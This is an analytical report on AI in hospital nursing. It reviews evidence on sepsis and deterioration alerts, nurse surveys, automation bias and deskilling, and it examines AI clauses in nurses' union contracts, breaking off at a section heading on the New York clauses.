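Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which a hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 health care organizations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems. Both versions scored each patient every 15 minutes, but only the new one triggered alerts.

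The new version was better at every site. The researchers set each model's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. Staff would therefore face three to seven false alarms for each correct one, instead of six to 13.

The table applies the 2021 calculation to the new figures. Its numbers are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

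| Per 1,000 patients | With sepsis | Flagged correctly | Missed | Flagged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, first version | 66 | 22 | 44 | 160 |
| Michigan, second version | 41 | 25 | 16 | 160 |
| Oregon Health & Science, second version | 64 | 38 | 26 | 110 |
| Emory, second version | 35 | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| MetroHealth, second version | 18 | 11 | 7 | 40 |

The two Michigan rows are only loosely comparable, since the later study included emergency patients and defined sepsis differently. Still, they suggest that the new version finds a much larger share of cases but doesn't flag fewer patients by mistake.

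These figures count each patient once, but a nurse may get several alerts about the same patient. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to answer or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours of an alert. Blocking repeat alerts for eight hours substantially cut the number of alerts, but the remaining ones were no more accurate.

When the new model correctly predicted sepsis, its first alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. But it can't produce a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria before it could produce one. It also performed worse at the two sites that each consisted of a single large academic hospital.

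The study counted a patient as septic only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could count as correct partly because it had prompted those orders. This problem is hard to avoid, but sepsis rates at the four systems did not change after the switch, which makes a large distortion unlikely. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

Studies of other sepsis tools have found lower death rates. Roy Adams and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2022 on TREWS, a system used at five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis, deaths were about 19% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Clinicians may respond faster when a case is obvious or a shift is quiet, which could account for part of the difference. Aaron Boussina and colleagues found a 17% relative fall in sepsis deaths after two San Diego emergency departments introduced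 COMPOSER, a system that sent its alerts to nurses. They compared deaths before and after the change, so other improvements in care might have contributed.

In the SCREEN trial, published in *JAMA* in 2025, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues switched on electronic sepsis screening ward by ward, in random order, at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The trial included about 60,000 patients. After adjustment, the risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts on. The software used a fixed rule based on breathing, blood pressure and mental state, and did not use machine learning.

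Even Epic's first sepsis model may have helped in the right setting. At MetroHealth, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned emergency patients to have their sepsis warnings displayed or not. Patients whose warnings were displayed received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The alert also notified a pharmacist (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*), so someone besides the nurse was ready to act on it. A mediocre prediction that gets a good response may help patients more than an accurate one sent to a nurse who is already busy.

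### What nurses reported in surveys

In the 2024 National Nurses United survey, 29% said they could not override AI. Sixty percent did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing the technology, according to Advisory Board (2024), a health care research company. Among nurses whose workplaces used automated predictions of outcomes, complications or discharge needs, 40% said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgment. Among nurses with automated handoff reports, 48% said the reports didn't match their own assessments.

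The survey can't establish that 40% of American nurses, or even 40% of the union's members, are unable to change a score. The respondents made up about 1% of the union's membership, and nurses who'd had trouble with AI were probably more likely to answer, which a larger sample would not fix. The union also campaigns for limits on AI, and its members may have heard its arguments before they answered.

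The survey is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. Nurses know firsthand whether their software lets them change a number. Even if the true share who can't is far below 40%, some hospitals have evidently set up their software to prevent it. The 60% figure also indicates the mood among active union members, who are likely the ones who answer surveys and whose demands a union takes into bargaining.

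The 48% figure is harder to interpret because when a report doesn't match the nurse's assessment, either could be wrong. To find out, someone would have to track what happened to the patients, as the sepsis researchers did.

Changing a score is also different from overriding a decision. A hospital has good reason not to let staff edit a calculated risk score, just as it would not let them edit a lab result. This restriction does little harm if a nurse can record her disagreement and treat the patient as she sees fit, but much more if the score triggers a mandatory blood test or determines how many nurses work the next shift.

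The consulting firm McKinsey, which advises hospitals, found more favorable views of AI in a survey of more than 500 US nurses. In *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, nearly 65% reported using more AI tools than a year earlier, and nurses said they believed strongly in the technology's potential. But McKinsey concluded that AI had so far left the fundamentals of care largely unchanged. The two surveys are compatible, because nurses can think well of the technology and still distrust the people who decide how to use it.

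### A warning system that uses nurses' judgment

The best evidence that AI can help hospital patients comes from CONCERN, a system built on what nurses do when they are worried. Developed by Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and colleagues, it looks for signs that a nurse is watching a patient more closely than the rules require. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives two examples. In one, a nurse checks vital signs every two hours when her unit's policy calls for every six. In the other, a nurse holds back a scheduled dose of a heart drug because the patient's pulse is near 60 and is usually about 90.

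Neither action would set off an ordinary alarm, but each reflects a nurse's opinion that something has changed. The software combines many such patterns from the past 24 hours and updates the patient's risk score every hour. It displays the score as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. The icon doesn't interrupt anyone, and clicking it shows the reasons for the score.

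Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) described the trial in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, and *Nature Medicine* published it in April 2025. They randomly assigned half of 74 units in four hospitals in the northeastern United States to display the score and the other half to continue as usual. The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems between October 2020 and October 2022. It covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in palliative care or with do-not-resuscitate orders.

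Patients on units with the score had a 36% lower risk of dying at any given time in their stay. Of these patients, 0.55% died, compared with 0.95% of the others. NEJM Journal Watch calculated that this meant one death avoided for every 250 patients. Patients on units with the score also had a slightly lower risk of sepsis. Their risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 25% higher, which the researchers attribute to staff recognizing trouble earlier. The rates of cardiac arrest and readmission did not differ significantly.

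The researchers first reported that hospital stays were 11% shorter. They later corrected the result, and the new figure that Yin and colleagues give implies a reduction of about 4%.

The trial counted only each patient's first serious event, so a patient who was transferred to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer. More transfers could therefore have made the death rate look lower than it was, but they can't explain the whole result. At the usual-care rate, the group with the score would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers, before any adjustment. It had 181 deaths and 505 transfers. Even if all 58 extra transferred patients had died, the group would have had 239 deaths, still well below the expected 314.

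The trial had other weaknesses. Staff knew which units had the score, and the people who built the system also ran the trial. The researchers had planned to compare whole units, but so many patients moved between units with and without the score that they compared individual patients instead. A 36% reduction is also very large for an icon on a screen, and an independent trial would probably find a smaller benefit.

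CONCERN depends on nurses having time to act on their worries. A nurse with too many patients may skip an extra check she would like to make, and the score could then stay green for a patient she is worried about. Rossetti and colleagues note that the system worked despite poor staffing during the pandemic. But a hospital that used such software to justify giving each nurse more patients might weaken the signal that makes it useful. Rossetti also mentions that nurses might chart differently once they know the software uses their charting. After an interim check of the model at the first health system, the team concluded that it needed no update.

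Warning systems in general have a weaker record. Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomized trials of systems meant to catch deterioration outside intensive care. For systems based on predictive models, the combined estimate for deaths was slightly unfavorable, but it was too uncertain to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. They excluded CONCERN from this calculation because it also covered intensive care units. In one of the trials, clinicians apparently valued the risk display enough to move patients who seemed sicker into beds where it was on, which undermined the comparison.

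### When the prediction is wrong

A trial like CONCERN measures a tool's average effect, which can hide the cases where the tool misleads people. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, used a simulation of remote patient monitoring to create such cases. They recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed vital signs and lab results for ten patients and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that each patient would need emergency care.

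Participants had no AI help for some patients. For others, they saw the software's estimate of the percentage chance of an emergency, notes highlighting relevant data, or both. The researchers included patients for whom the software was right and some for whom it was badly wrong.

Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. Highlighted data had little effect, even when they contradicted the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

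The participants often followed the software's wrong predictions, even though they were completely free to disregard them and had all the patient's data in front of them. This challenges the common reassurance about AI in hospitals that a nurse always makes the final decision. If working nurses behave the same way, a contractual right to override an alert would help only those who notice that the alert is wrong.

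It is uncertain whether they do, because nearly all the participants were students, and 12 nurses are too few to show what experience changes. The participants also couldn't examine the patient, whereas a nurse at the bedside can often tell within seconds that a patient the computer rates as stable looks terrible. Telesitters and remote nurses are in much the same position as the students, so the finding probably applies best to virtual nursing.

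The experiment also found that neither the participants nor the software did better in every case. That is a good argument for combining them, but doing so does not always improve accuracy. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, a 2025 study of emergency departments, found that a model alone was right 86.7% of the time about whether a patient would be admitted. When the researchers added the triage nurse's prediction as a vote, accuracy was 86.2%.

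Nurses' judgment still has value alongside a model's, and researchers have good reason to treat it as data, but how they collect it matters a great deal. Admission depends heavily on age, history and hospital routine, which are all in the record. The nurse could also answer only yes or no, so a strong suspicion counted the same as a guess. CONCERN got much more from nurses by drawing on hundreds of small decisions about care.

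### Loss of skill

Nurses also worry that they or their younger colleagues will lose the ability to work without the software. The most discussed evidence concerns doctors. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy. They compared procedures that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after.

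The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives these figures and treats them as an early signal, which seems right. The difference is large enough to matter to patients, since a missed growth can become cancer, and it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the procedures were not assigned at random, so the patients in the second period may have been healthier, or the doctors may have used AI for the more suspicious cases.

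Spotting a growth on a video screen is also a narrow visual task that a doctor repeats many times a week, while nursing assessment draws on touch, conversation and memory of how the patient looked yesterday. The closest parallel in nursing is probably watching a monitor for falls, where software also highlights what deserves attention. A hospital could test for the same effect by turning off the alerts on some shifts and counting how many risky movements staff caught, though it would need another safeguard for patients.

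### Virtual nursing and ambient documentation

K. Jane Muir and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 880 hospital nurses in ten states who worked with virtual nurses, and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. Of these nurses, 57% said virtual nursing had not reduced their workload, and some said it had increased it. About half thought it had improved the quality of care, though few thought the improvement was large.

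This survey has an advantage over the union's because the researchers had no contract to negotiate. It still measures impressions, though, and it combines very different programs. A remote nurse who completes an admission saves bedside nurses more time than one who only watches for falls and calls someone to the room. A majority of nurses elsewhere did not notice a lighter load. This doesn't contradict Allegheny Health Network's report that its trial at Forbes Hospital gave nurses more time with patients, but that report came from the hospital system that had chosen the technology.

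The better evidence on ambient documentation comes from doctors' offices. In a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two AI documentation products or keep to their usual routine. One product cut the time doctors spent on each note by about 10% compared with the control group, while the other made no clear difference. The doctors used the software in only about a third of their visits, so it may have saved more time per note when they did use it.

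A saving of 10% is useful but far smaller than many hospitals' accounts of the software suggest. It may not carry over to nurses, whose charting relies less on conversation. Advocate Health, a large hospital system that gives the software to nurses, claimed stronger results in the Fierce Healthcare opinion piece *AI won’t fix nurse burnout. Nurses will*. It reported that more than 80% of users noticed meaningful time savings and that charting after hours had fallen. It requires the nurse who gave the care to review and edit every draft.

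A fair test would also count the time that review takes. If a nurse spends five minutes less typing and four minutes more checking, she saves one minute. She may still prefer the new routine, since talking to a patient is more pleasant than typing with her back turned, but one minute wouldn't let her take on another patient.

The newest systems, which can carry out several steps of a task without a prompt for each one, have been tested even less in nurses' work. A November 2026 review, *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, identified 13 reports, only two of which evaluated nurses using such a system in live work. The reports did not establish a lasting benefit to patients or a reduction in nurses' total workload. None examined what happened when the AI made a mistake and someone was held responsible. According to the review, these gaps don't prove the systems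 unsafe or ineffective.

### The AI Now Institute's report

In November 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, published the most detailed recent account of nurses' own experience with AI, written by Wells and Park. They held focus groups with nurses, reviewed industry and news sources, and compiled an inventory of the AI tools a nurse may encounter in a day, which they revised after discussing it at a workshop. They then closely examined Timpani, which schedules nurses; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and Epic's charting tools.

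Their inventory includes software that learns from data but not older scores that assign points by fixed rules, such as the Braden scale for bedsore risk. This boundary is reasonable, but it excludes some tools that raise the same problems. A fixed score can also trigger a protocol that a nurse considers wrong for her patient, and the definition would exclude the software in the SCREEN trial.

In their report, Wells and Park call AI a marketing term, deny that there is a shortage of nurses, and describe the spread of AI through hospitals as haphazard and apparently covert. They argue that a tool should be judged by how it changes who holds power at work, as well as by technical measures. Hospitals would dispute much of this, especially the claim about the shortage.

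Focus groups can uncover problems that no one thought to put in a survey. For example, Susan, the report's fictional composite nurse, spends a week looking for anyone on staff with the authority to override the scheduling software. But neither her story nor a focus group can establish how common that is. The report also cites the National Nurses United survey in support of its account, so the report and the survey aren't fully independent evidence.

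Wells and Park's most practical contribution may be the inventory. Nurses can't object to an AI system setting their shifts, and their union can't bargain over it, unless they know it is in use. Wells and Park include a guide for nurses who want to inventory their own workplace.

### Which worries have evidence behind them

The worry about false alarms has the strongest support, because researchers have measured false alarms at several hospitals and with two versions of the same product. The variation in false alarms between hospitals matters as much as the average. This research would directly support a contract that required the hospital to test an alert on its own patients and share the results with nurses. Wong and colleagues recommend the local test.

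Decent evidence also supports the fear that software will displace clinical judgment, though it comes from a simulation and a union's survey. The two support different remedies. Nurses who can't override a system need the authority to do so, while those who have it but still follow a wrong prediction need practice with cases in which the software fails, and perhaps a display that makes the prediction less prominent than the patient's data.

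The colonoscopy evidence on loss of skill is a better reason for monitoring than for a ban. The benefits in the CONCERN and SCREEN trials are a strong argument against keeping warning systems out of hospitals entirely. If those results hold up elsewhere, a clause that blocked every predictive alert could lead to preventable deaths.

The worry that hospitals will use time saved by AI to give each nurse more patients has the least direct evidence. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce*, a November 2026 review, considers the research too immature to support broad claims that AI improves workload or retention. This uncertainty weakens hospitals' arguments as well as unions', because a hospital that wants to raise the number of patients per nurse can't cite solid evidence that the software lets nurses care for more. The most useful data would be the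 number of patients per nurse on each unit before and after a tool arrived, which hospitals already have in their staffing records.

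## The first AI clauses in nurses' contracts, 2024 and 2025

Nurses' unions were bargaining over software long before hospitals bought generative AI. During George W. Bush's presidency, when federal officials were promoting computer systems as a remedy for medical errors, the California Nurses Association (CNA) proposed contract language to create a "technology assessment group" of registered nurses. According to an article from that time in National Nurses United's archive, the group would evaluate new systems and write standards for their use, and it could request information and demonstrations from hospitals and vendors. CNA also wanted new technology to be optional for caregivers.

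CNA is now an affiliate of National Nurses United, whose guide for members, *RNs In Motion*, lists the contract language that the two organizations came to favor. Under this language, technology may not limit a nurse's clinical judgment or stop her from acting as the patient's advocate. It should add to her skills, and clinicians should remain accountable for decisions.

The University of California (2026) has posted a draft of its contract with CNA, which runs from November 2025 to January 2030. The technology article repeats some of this language almost word for word and adds "including artificial intelligence (AI)". An AI clause can therefore be an older technology clause that now names AI as an example. Nurses whose contracts have only the older wording may already have some protection, since a sepsis model is technology even if the contract doesn't mention AI.

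Hospitals' newer tools made AI a separate subject of bargaining. In a 2025 column, Pat Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), objected to software that reviews charts before a shift ends and questions nurses' judgment. She also described tools that track how long a nurse takes to dispense a drug, and telehealth companies that bring in low-wage nurses from nonunion states. Kane believes such tools record nurses partly to train machines to do nurses' jobs, but her column gives no evidence of that purpose.

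Other union leaders share her worry about monitoring. Jamie Brown, president of the Michigan Nurses Association, told a federal hearing that tools marketed for patient care also track workers, and that management software uses the data to make inaccurate decisions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some nurses see AI as workplace ‘surveillance’*. But the unions mostly ask for control over the technology rather than a ban. "Nurses are not against AI," Kathy Dennis, a CNA board member, told Merrilees of The Sacramento Bee. Merrilees expected AI to be a major issue in contract talks, alongside wages and staffing ratios.

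### HCA's 17 hospitals and the claim about Mission

In October 2024, nurses at 17 HCA Healthcare hospitals ratified three-year contracts that together contained an unusually large set of AI clauses. HCA is one of the largest hospital companies in the United States. The contracts cover more than 8,500 nurses in six states, and ten of the hospitals are in Florida. Nurses had authorized strikes, but the two sides settled before the union called any.

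National Nurses United's *Nurses at 17 HCA facilities in six states ratify new union contracts* (2024) says the new contract language will ensure that nurses "have a say in the implementation of new technology like artificial intelligence". An HCA spokesperson quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* replied that the company works closely with doctors and nurses to identify and develop technology, without confirming or disputing the union's description of the clause.

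One of the 17 is Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, where the union represents more than 1,600 nurses. The union later told Healthcare Brew that Mission's 2024 contract ensures the hospital won't use AI without the union's approval. That is a much stronger claim than saying nurses have a say, because it would mean the union could stop a project instead of only objecting to it.

Neither Healthcare Brew nor the union's 2024 announcement quotes the clause, and Mission did not respond to Healthcare Brew's request for comment, so the veto is unconfirmed. There is some reason to doubt it, because the announcement covers all 17 hospitals, including Mission, and describes only a say in implementation. A union that had won a veto over AI from a company as large as HCA would have had good reason to advertise it. Mission's nurses may have won stronger local terms, and Hannah Drummond, their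 chief representative, said they had "forced their hand through our collective power". But it is safer to conclude that the nurses have a right to be heard about AI and may not have the power to block it.

The two sides settled during Hurricane Helene, when the hospital lost power for several days and staff had to chart on paper. Drummond told Healthcare Brew that nurses who had come to rely on generative AI would have been in serious trouble. That is a good argument for nurses to practice working without the software, though giving them a say or a veto would not guarantee that they do.

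### South Shore's right of review

The evidence is more consistent for South Shore University Hospital, a Northwell hospital in Bay Shore, New York. Its roughly 900 nurses reached a three-year agreement on March 11, 2025, after bargaining through the night, which averted a strike planned for March 17. They ratified it within days. NYSNA's *Victory* (2025) calls the agreement the first nurses' contract in New York State that lets nurses "review and make recommendations prior to and during the implementation" of AI. The right, which Newsday described as input, covers any AI that could affect nurses.

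The hospital must therefore let nurses examine the technology and hear their recommendations, but the union's description does not mention any duty to follow them. The words "and during" may prove the most useful part, because they extend the nurses' right past the first day of use. Nurses can judge a screen layout before a tool goes live, but they can find out how many false alarms it produces on their own unit only once it is running.

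NYSNA raised the issue in its New York City negotiations, and its members at Montefiore and Mount Sinai won AI protections in February 2026, according to the union's account in Fortune (2026).

### Seven types of clause

Contract texts are more informative than short union summaries, which rarely reveal what an employer must do. Two examples are the University of California's draft and 1199SEIU's *Kaleida Health Master Negotiations 2025 Proposal* (2025), an AI article dated June 20, 2025, from talks at a hospital system in western New York. Nearly 8,000 Kaleida workers, including nurses, ratified a contract that July. 1199SEIU's *2025-2028 3-Year Contract with Kaleida Health* (2025) lists the AI article among those that changed, so the final wording may differ from the proposal.

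A third text is the 2025 agreement between Kaiser Permanente, a large health system based in California, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) reproduces it in full.

The last column of the table is an inference from the wording and the remedies arbitrators commonly use. It does not describe actual awards.

| Type of clause | Example | What the employer must do | What an arbitrator could order |
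|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Kaleida proposal | Tell the unions 120 days before buying AI, "when practicable" | Belated notice, talks over the effects and possibly a pause |
| Review before use | South Shore | Let nurses examine AI and make recommendations | A proper review, possibly with a pause until it is complete |
| Joint committee | Kaiser and the Alliance | Set up the committee and share plans with it | Meetings and information |
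| Union consent | Mission, by the union's account | Get the union's approval before using AI | A halt until the union agrees |
| Protection of clinical judgment | University of California | Let nurses act on their own assessment | Reversal of discipline, with back pay |
| Ban on replacing staff | University of California | Keep technology from replacing the nurse's role in care | Reinstatement, with back pay |
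| Limits on monitoring | Kaleida proposal | Not use AI solely to monitor or discipline employees | Reversal of discipline, with back pay |

The protection of clinical judgment is among the easier clauses to enforce, because a breach often harms a particular nurse. The University of California's contract bars technology from limiting nurses' judgment in assessing patients and planning their care. Suppose one of the university's hospitals suspends a nurse for three days because she skipped a blood test that a software alert called for and that she considered unnecessary. An arbitrator who agreed with her could restore the three days' pay. The university might argue that it punished her for breaking a protocol and that the software was irrelevant, so the outcome could depend on who wrote the protocol and why.

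Violations of a right to take part in a decision are harder to remedy. The same contract entitles nurses from a professional practice committee to participate in the "selection, design, building and validation" of technology that affects nursing care. If the university bought a system without them, the union could ask the arbitrator to reopen the choice. But the arbitrator is allowed only to restore the "pay, benefits, or rights lost" to the nurse. The university could argue that including nurses in the remaining stages restores the right, and it could cite its reserved power to introduce new methods and equipment. So the nurses might well win the case and still have to use the system.

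The wording of that one article matters more because both parties waived any further duty to bargain until the contract ends, even on subjects they had not thought of when they signed. If the university's hospitals start using a new kind of AI in 2028, the union generally can't demand negotiations over it and will instead have to show that the university violated an express provision of the contract.

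Kaleida's proposal would have given the union notice of a new tool, and so time to prepare. After buying the tool, the hospital system would have had to keep consulting the employees who would use it and, on request, bargain over its effects on wages, hours and working conditions. But the proposal called for notice only "when practicable", which would have given the hospital an excuse to notify the union after a tool was already running, when notice is of little use. The proposal also states that nothing in it limits management's right to decide what technology to buy.

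The University of California's ban on replacing staff protects "the Nurse's role" but doesn't set a number of nurses. If a hospital installed cameras and then left five nursing jobs vacant as people retired, no current nurse would have lost pay, and an arbitrator would have nobody to compensate. A staffing ratio is easier to enforce in that situation because anyone can count the patients per nurse.

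Kaleida's proposal did not ban job losses. It called for retraining first, then moves into hard-to-fill jobs, and finally the contract's ordinary layoff procedure. Severance pay was open to bargaining, but only for employees who lost their jobs "solely as a result" of AI. Hospitals usually cut jobs for several reasons at once, so few employees might qualify.

The word "solely" also weakens the proposal's limit on monitoring. The drug-dispensing software that Kane described has a safety purpose, since narcotics are dangerous in large doses, so a hospital could say it does not use the software "solely" to watch nurses. A clause barring the hospital from using such data to discipline nurses, whatever the software's main purpose, would be much harder to evade. The proposal would also have exempted AI used for workplace security.

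A right of consent would be the simplest to enforce, because the arbitrator would only have to establish whether the union had agreed. That is also why an employer is least likely to grant it.

Unions copy clauses from one another, so weak wording can spread along with strong wording. Penn State's labor school now collects AI language from health care contracts and scheduled a session on model clauses for May 2026, according to the university's *Learning Collaborative on Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Healthcare Unions and Union Leaders*.

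### The agreement between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance

Kaiser Permanente provides insurance and care to 12.9 million members and has more than 240,000 employees. The Alliance represents about 62,000 of those employees, including nurses, technicians and service workers. Under a formal partnership that began in 1997, Kaiser and its unions jointly run training programs and try to solve problems outside ordinary bargaining. An early agreement under the partnership protects employees against layoffs when technology changes. The Alliance therefore entered the AI talks with job security largely covered and could concentrate on who makes decisions.

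In February 2025, well before the formal talks, about 300 Alliance leaders and 80 Kaiser leaders met to prepare at a joint conference, which is rare in American bargaining. Some union members there feared that AI would take their jobs, while others were already using it at work.

The two sides then assigned the topic of AI to a separate subgroup, with 17 representatives from each side. It met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days at a time, and spent more than 150 hours in all. Two facilitators led it through interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something before anyone argues over terms. The facilitators' stock example was of two people who both demand an orange but may find that one wants the juice and the other the peel. The members also heard from outside experts and used chatbots to sort their lists of interests.

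Several requests from the unions failed. They asked for an inventory of the AI that Kaiser already used, but managers repeatedly said this might not be feasible because Kaiser's regions and units buy technology separately. The unions also asked to join Kaiser's existing technology committees, but managers objected that those committees deal with financial and confidential matters and require specialized knowledge. Managers argued at first that existing arrangements were good enough, but the subgroup concluded that these did not reliably reveal workers' concerns early.

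The two sides also disagreed over the word "override". Managers pointed out that the law already requires licensed clinicians to make their own decisions and holds them accountable for the results. The unions asked what would protect staff without licenses, whose experience might also lead them to disagree with the software. The final text omits the word and calls for AI to support clinicians' judgment and other employees' "professional practice". It also calls for people to check the software's output and step in "as appropriate".

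The agreement has a national part and a local part. The national part is a task force with five members from labor and five from management, including senior leaders from both sides and executives with experience in technology. Kaiser and the Alliance were to establish it within 120 days of ratification. It covers any technology project that affects two or more of Kaiser's regional markets, and other large projects if both sides agree. The task force shares information about planned technology, identifies training needs and recommends how to develop and introduce the technology. Either side can also raise concerns about AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline.

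Locally, the agreement relies on Kaiser's more than 3,500 active unit-based teams, in which frontline workers, managers and often doctors from one department work together to improve how the work gets done. Under the agreement, the teams are to receive training in innovation and suggest problems that technology might solve. The agreement also calls for improving the database of team projects so that it can record ideas as well as approved projects. A nurse in Oregon could then learn that a team in Georgia had already tried her idea, and whether it had worked.

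Kaiser's management keeps the most important powers. It decides what to buy and when, and whether to follow the task force's recommendations. The task force reviews a project in a single market only if both sides agree, even if the project affects thousands of workers. Kaiser must tell the union about new AI for monitoring productivity or performance, but only "per local practice", and disputes over that promise go through the local contracts. Employees will have input during the technology's life cycle, which "may include" the early stage of identifying the problem.

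An arbitrator could enforce little here beyond the duties to set up the bodies, hold discussions and share information. Kochan and colleagues say the opening statement of values sets no clear, enforceable guardrails. The parties also left open how the teams' suggestions would reach the task force. They considered using existing regional councils, but members thought these were overloaded and too different from one another.

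The agreement survived a bitter dispute over pay. Kaiser ended national bargaining with the Alliance in early 2026, and the parties attached the AI terms to each local contract that March. In July 2026, Kochan and colleagues still described the launch of the task force as a next step.

Their account is the fullest available of how a hospital system and its unions negotiated over AI, but it isn't detached. Kochan had advised the Alliance before the talks, and the unions drew on a framework he had presented to both sides. Kaiser and the Alliance could comment on a draft. The researchers attended some of the unions' private meetings and none of management's, so they had to infer more about what managers wanted.

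### How early nurses should be involved

The hardest argument at Kaiser was over the word "inception". The unions wanted workers involved from inception, meaning the point when someone first defines a problem and considers how to solve it. Managers agreed that early involvement could help, but some thought the earliest realistic point was when Kaiser planned a tool's introduction, after choosing it. The final agreement leaves out the word "inception" and promises "a forum for early engagement".

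Management's case rests partly on how quickly AI products change. Managers said that delay could harm patient care, frustrate staff and leave Kaiser behind its competitors. The risk to patients deserves weight, because if a warning system saves as many lives as CONCERN appeared to in its trial, each month of consultation could allow preventable deaths that the negotiators would not see.

Managers also doubted that busy union representatives could assess many unfamiliar products. Talks with vendors are often confidential. In a company as decentralized as Kaiser, ideas and pilot projects start in many places, so management might not learn of one until it was well under way. One manager warned that a contractual promise to involve workers at inception would lead to grievances because no one could say when a project had begun.

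The unions replied that managers were causing the delays they wanted to avoid. Their members described tools that Kaiser had bought or introduced before consulting the people who would use them, and others that left out the advice workers had given. Design flaws then surfaced during rollout, when they cost more to fix. Reid Health's nurses, for example, had to learn to speak their findings aloud before ambient documentation could work for them. A hospital that learns this after signing a contract may pay for software that its nurses can't use properly until it retrains them.

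Both sides can be right, because consultation takes time before a purchase but may save time afterwards. Two months of consultation saves time overall if it prevents four months of repairs, but delays the hospital unnecessarily if the tool would have worked well anyway. The unions' argument is therefore strongest for tools that change how nurses work, such as ambient documentation and scheduling software, and weaker for updates that run in the background.

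No one at Kaiser has yet measured which case is more common. Kochan and colleagues side with the unions, but they observed negotiations and did not study how any tools were later used. MIT Sloan's later summary, *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, reports as a research finding that frontline workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives reassured them. The original study presents this as an argument that the representatives made and managers seemed to accept. Kaiser could test the larger claim by comparing how long tools took to reach routine use with and without early involvement. The agreement already requires the task force to develop ways to assess its own effectiveness.

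The manager's worry about grievances is easier to address, because a contract can tie nurses' involvement to an event with a date. The University of California's nurses may take part whenever the university is "considering" new technology, which is early but as vague as "inception". South Shore's review comes before implementation, which is clearer, but the hospital may already have signed the purchase contract by then. Kaleida's proposal used a date that anyone could check, 120 days before the purchase. But four months before buying a product, a hospital has usually decided which problem it wants to solve, and that was the decision the Alliance most wanted to share.

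## Strikes, settlements and job cuts elsewhere, January to September 2026

On January 12, 2026, about 15,000 nurses in New York City went on strike at Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian, three private hospital systems. The last system settled 41 days later. Walkouts at Montefiore and Mount Sinai in 2023 had ended after three days (HealthDay, 2026). The new contracts at all three systems contain AI clauses. By July, the union was accusing Montefiore of breaking its AI clause by cutting 12 nursing jobs.

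### AI as a strike issue

New York City nurses struck mainly over staffing, health benefits and violence at work, according to AJMC's *Historic NYC Nursing Strike Ends With 3-Year Contract Wins* (2026). But their union, NYSNA, had been preparing for months to bargain over AI. In her 2025 column, Kane wrote that having a "real nurse" at the bedside, not AI, was a core part of the union's platform for the city's private hospitals. At a meeting on the city's hospitals that November, the union's president, Nancy Hagans, complained that hospitals bring in AI but "we're not part of the decision making", according to the journalist Erin Maher.

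Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, quoted picket signs about AI that read "Ask for a real nurse" and "Pay me like one of your AI robots". The article also reported that one company's AI nurse costs $9 an hour, against roughly $40 for a registered nurse. Nurses paid at the AI rate would take a steep pay cut, which is roughly what the union fears.

Four New York City safety-net hospitals, which treat many of the city's poorer patients, reached tentative agreements before the walkout. NYSNA's *Four NYC Safety-Net Hospitals Reach Tentative Agreements on a New Contract* lists "model AI language" among the terms and says the language will ensure that patients always have a real nurse at the bedside. Agreements at the wealthier Montefiore and Mount Sinai systems came later. About 10,500 nurses there ratified their contracts on February 11, with 86%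 to 96% in favor, according to NYSNA's *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026).

NewYork-Presbyterian's 4,200 nurses voted down a similar proposal from mediators and continued their strike. They reached a second deal on February 20 and approved it the next day with 93% in favor. Marcelo and Peltz (2026), in *New York nurses union wins 12% raise, AI safeguards*, reported that the union described the terms at all three systems in similar ways, citing raises of just over 12% in three years, more staff and protections against AI.

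### What the New York clauses require

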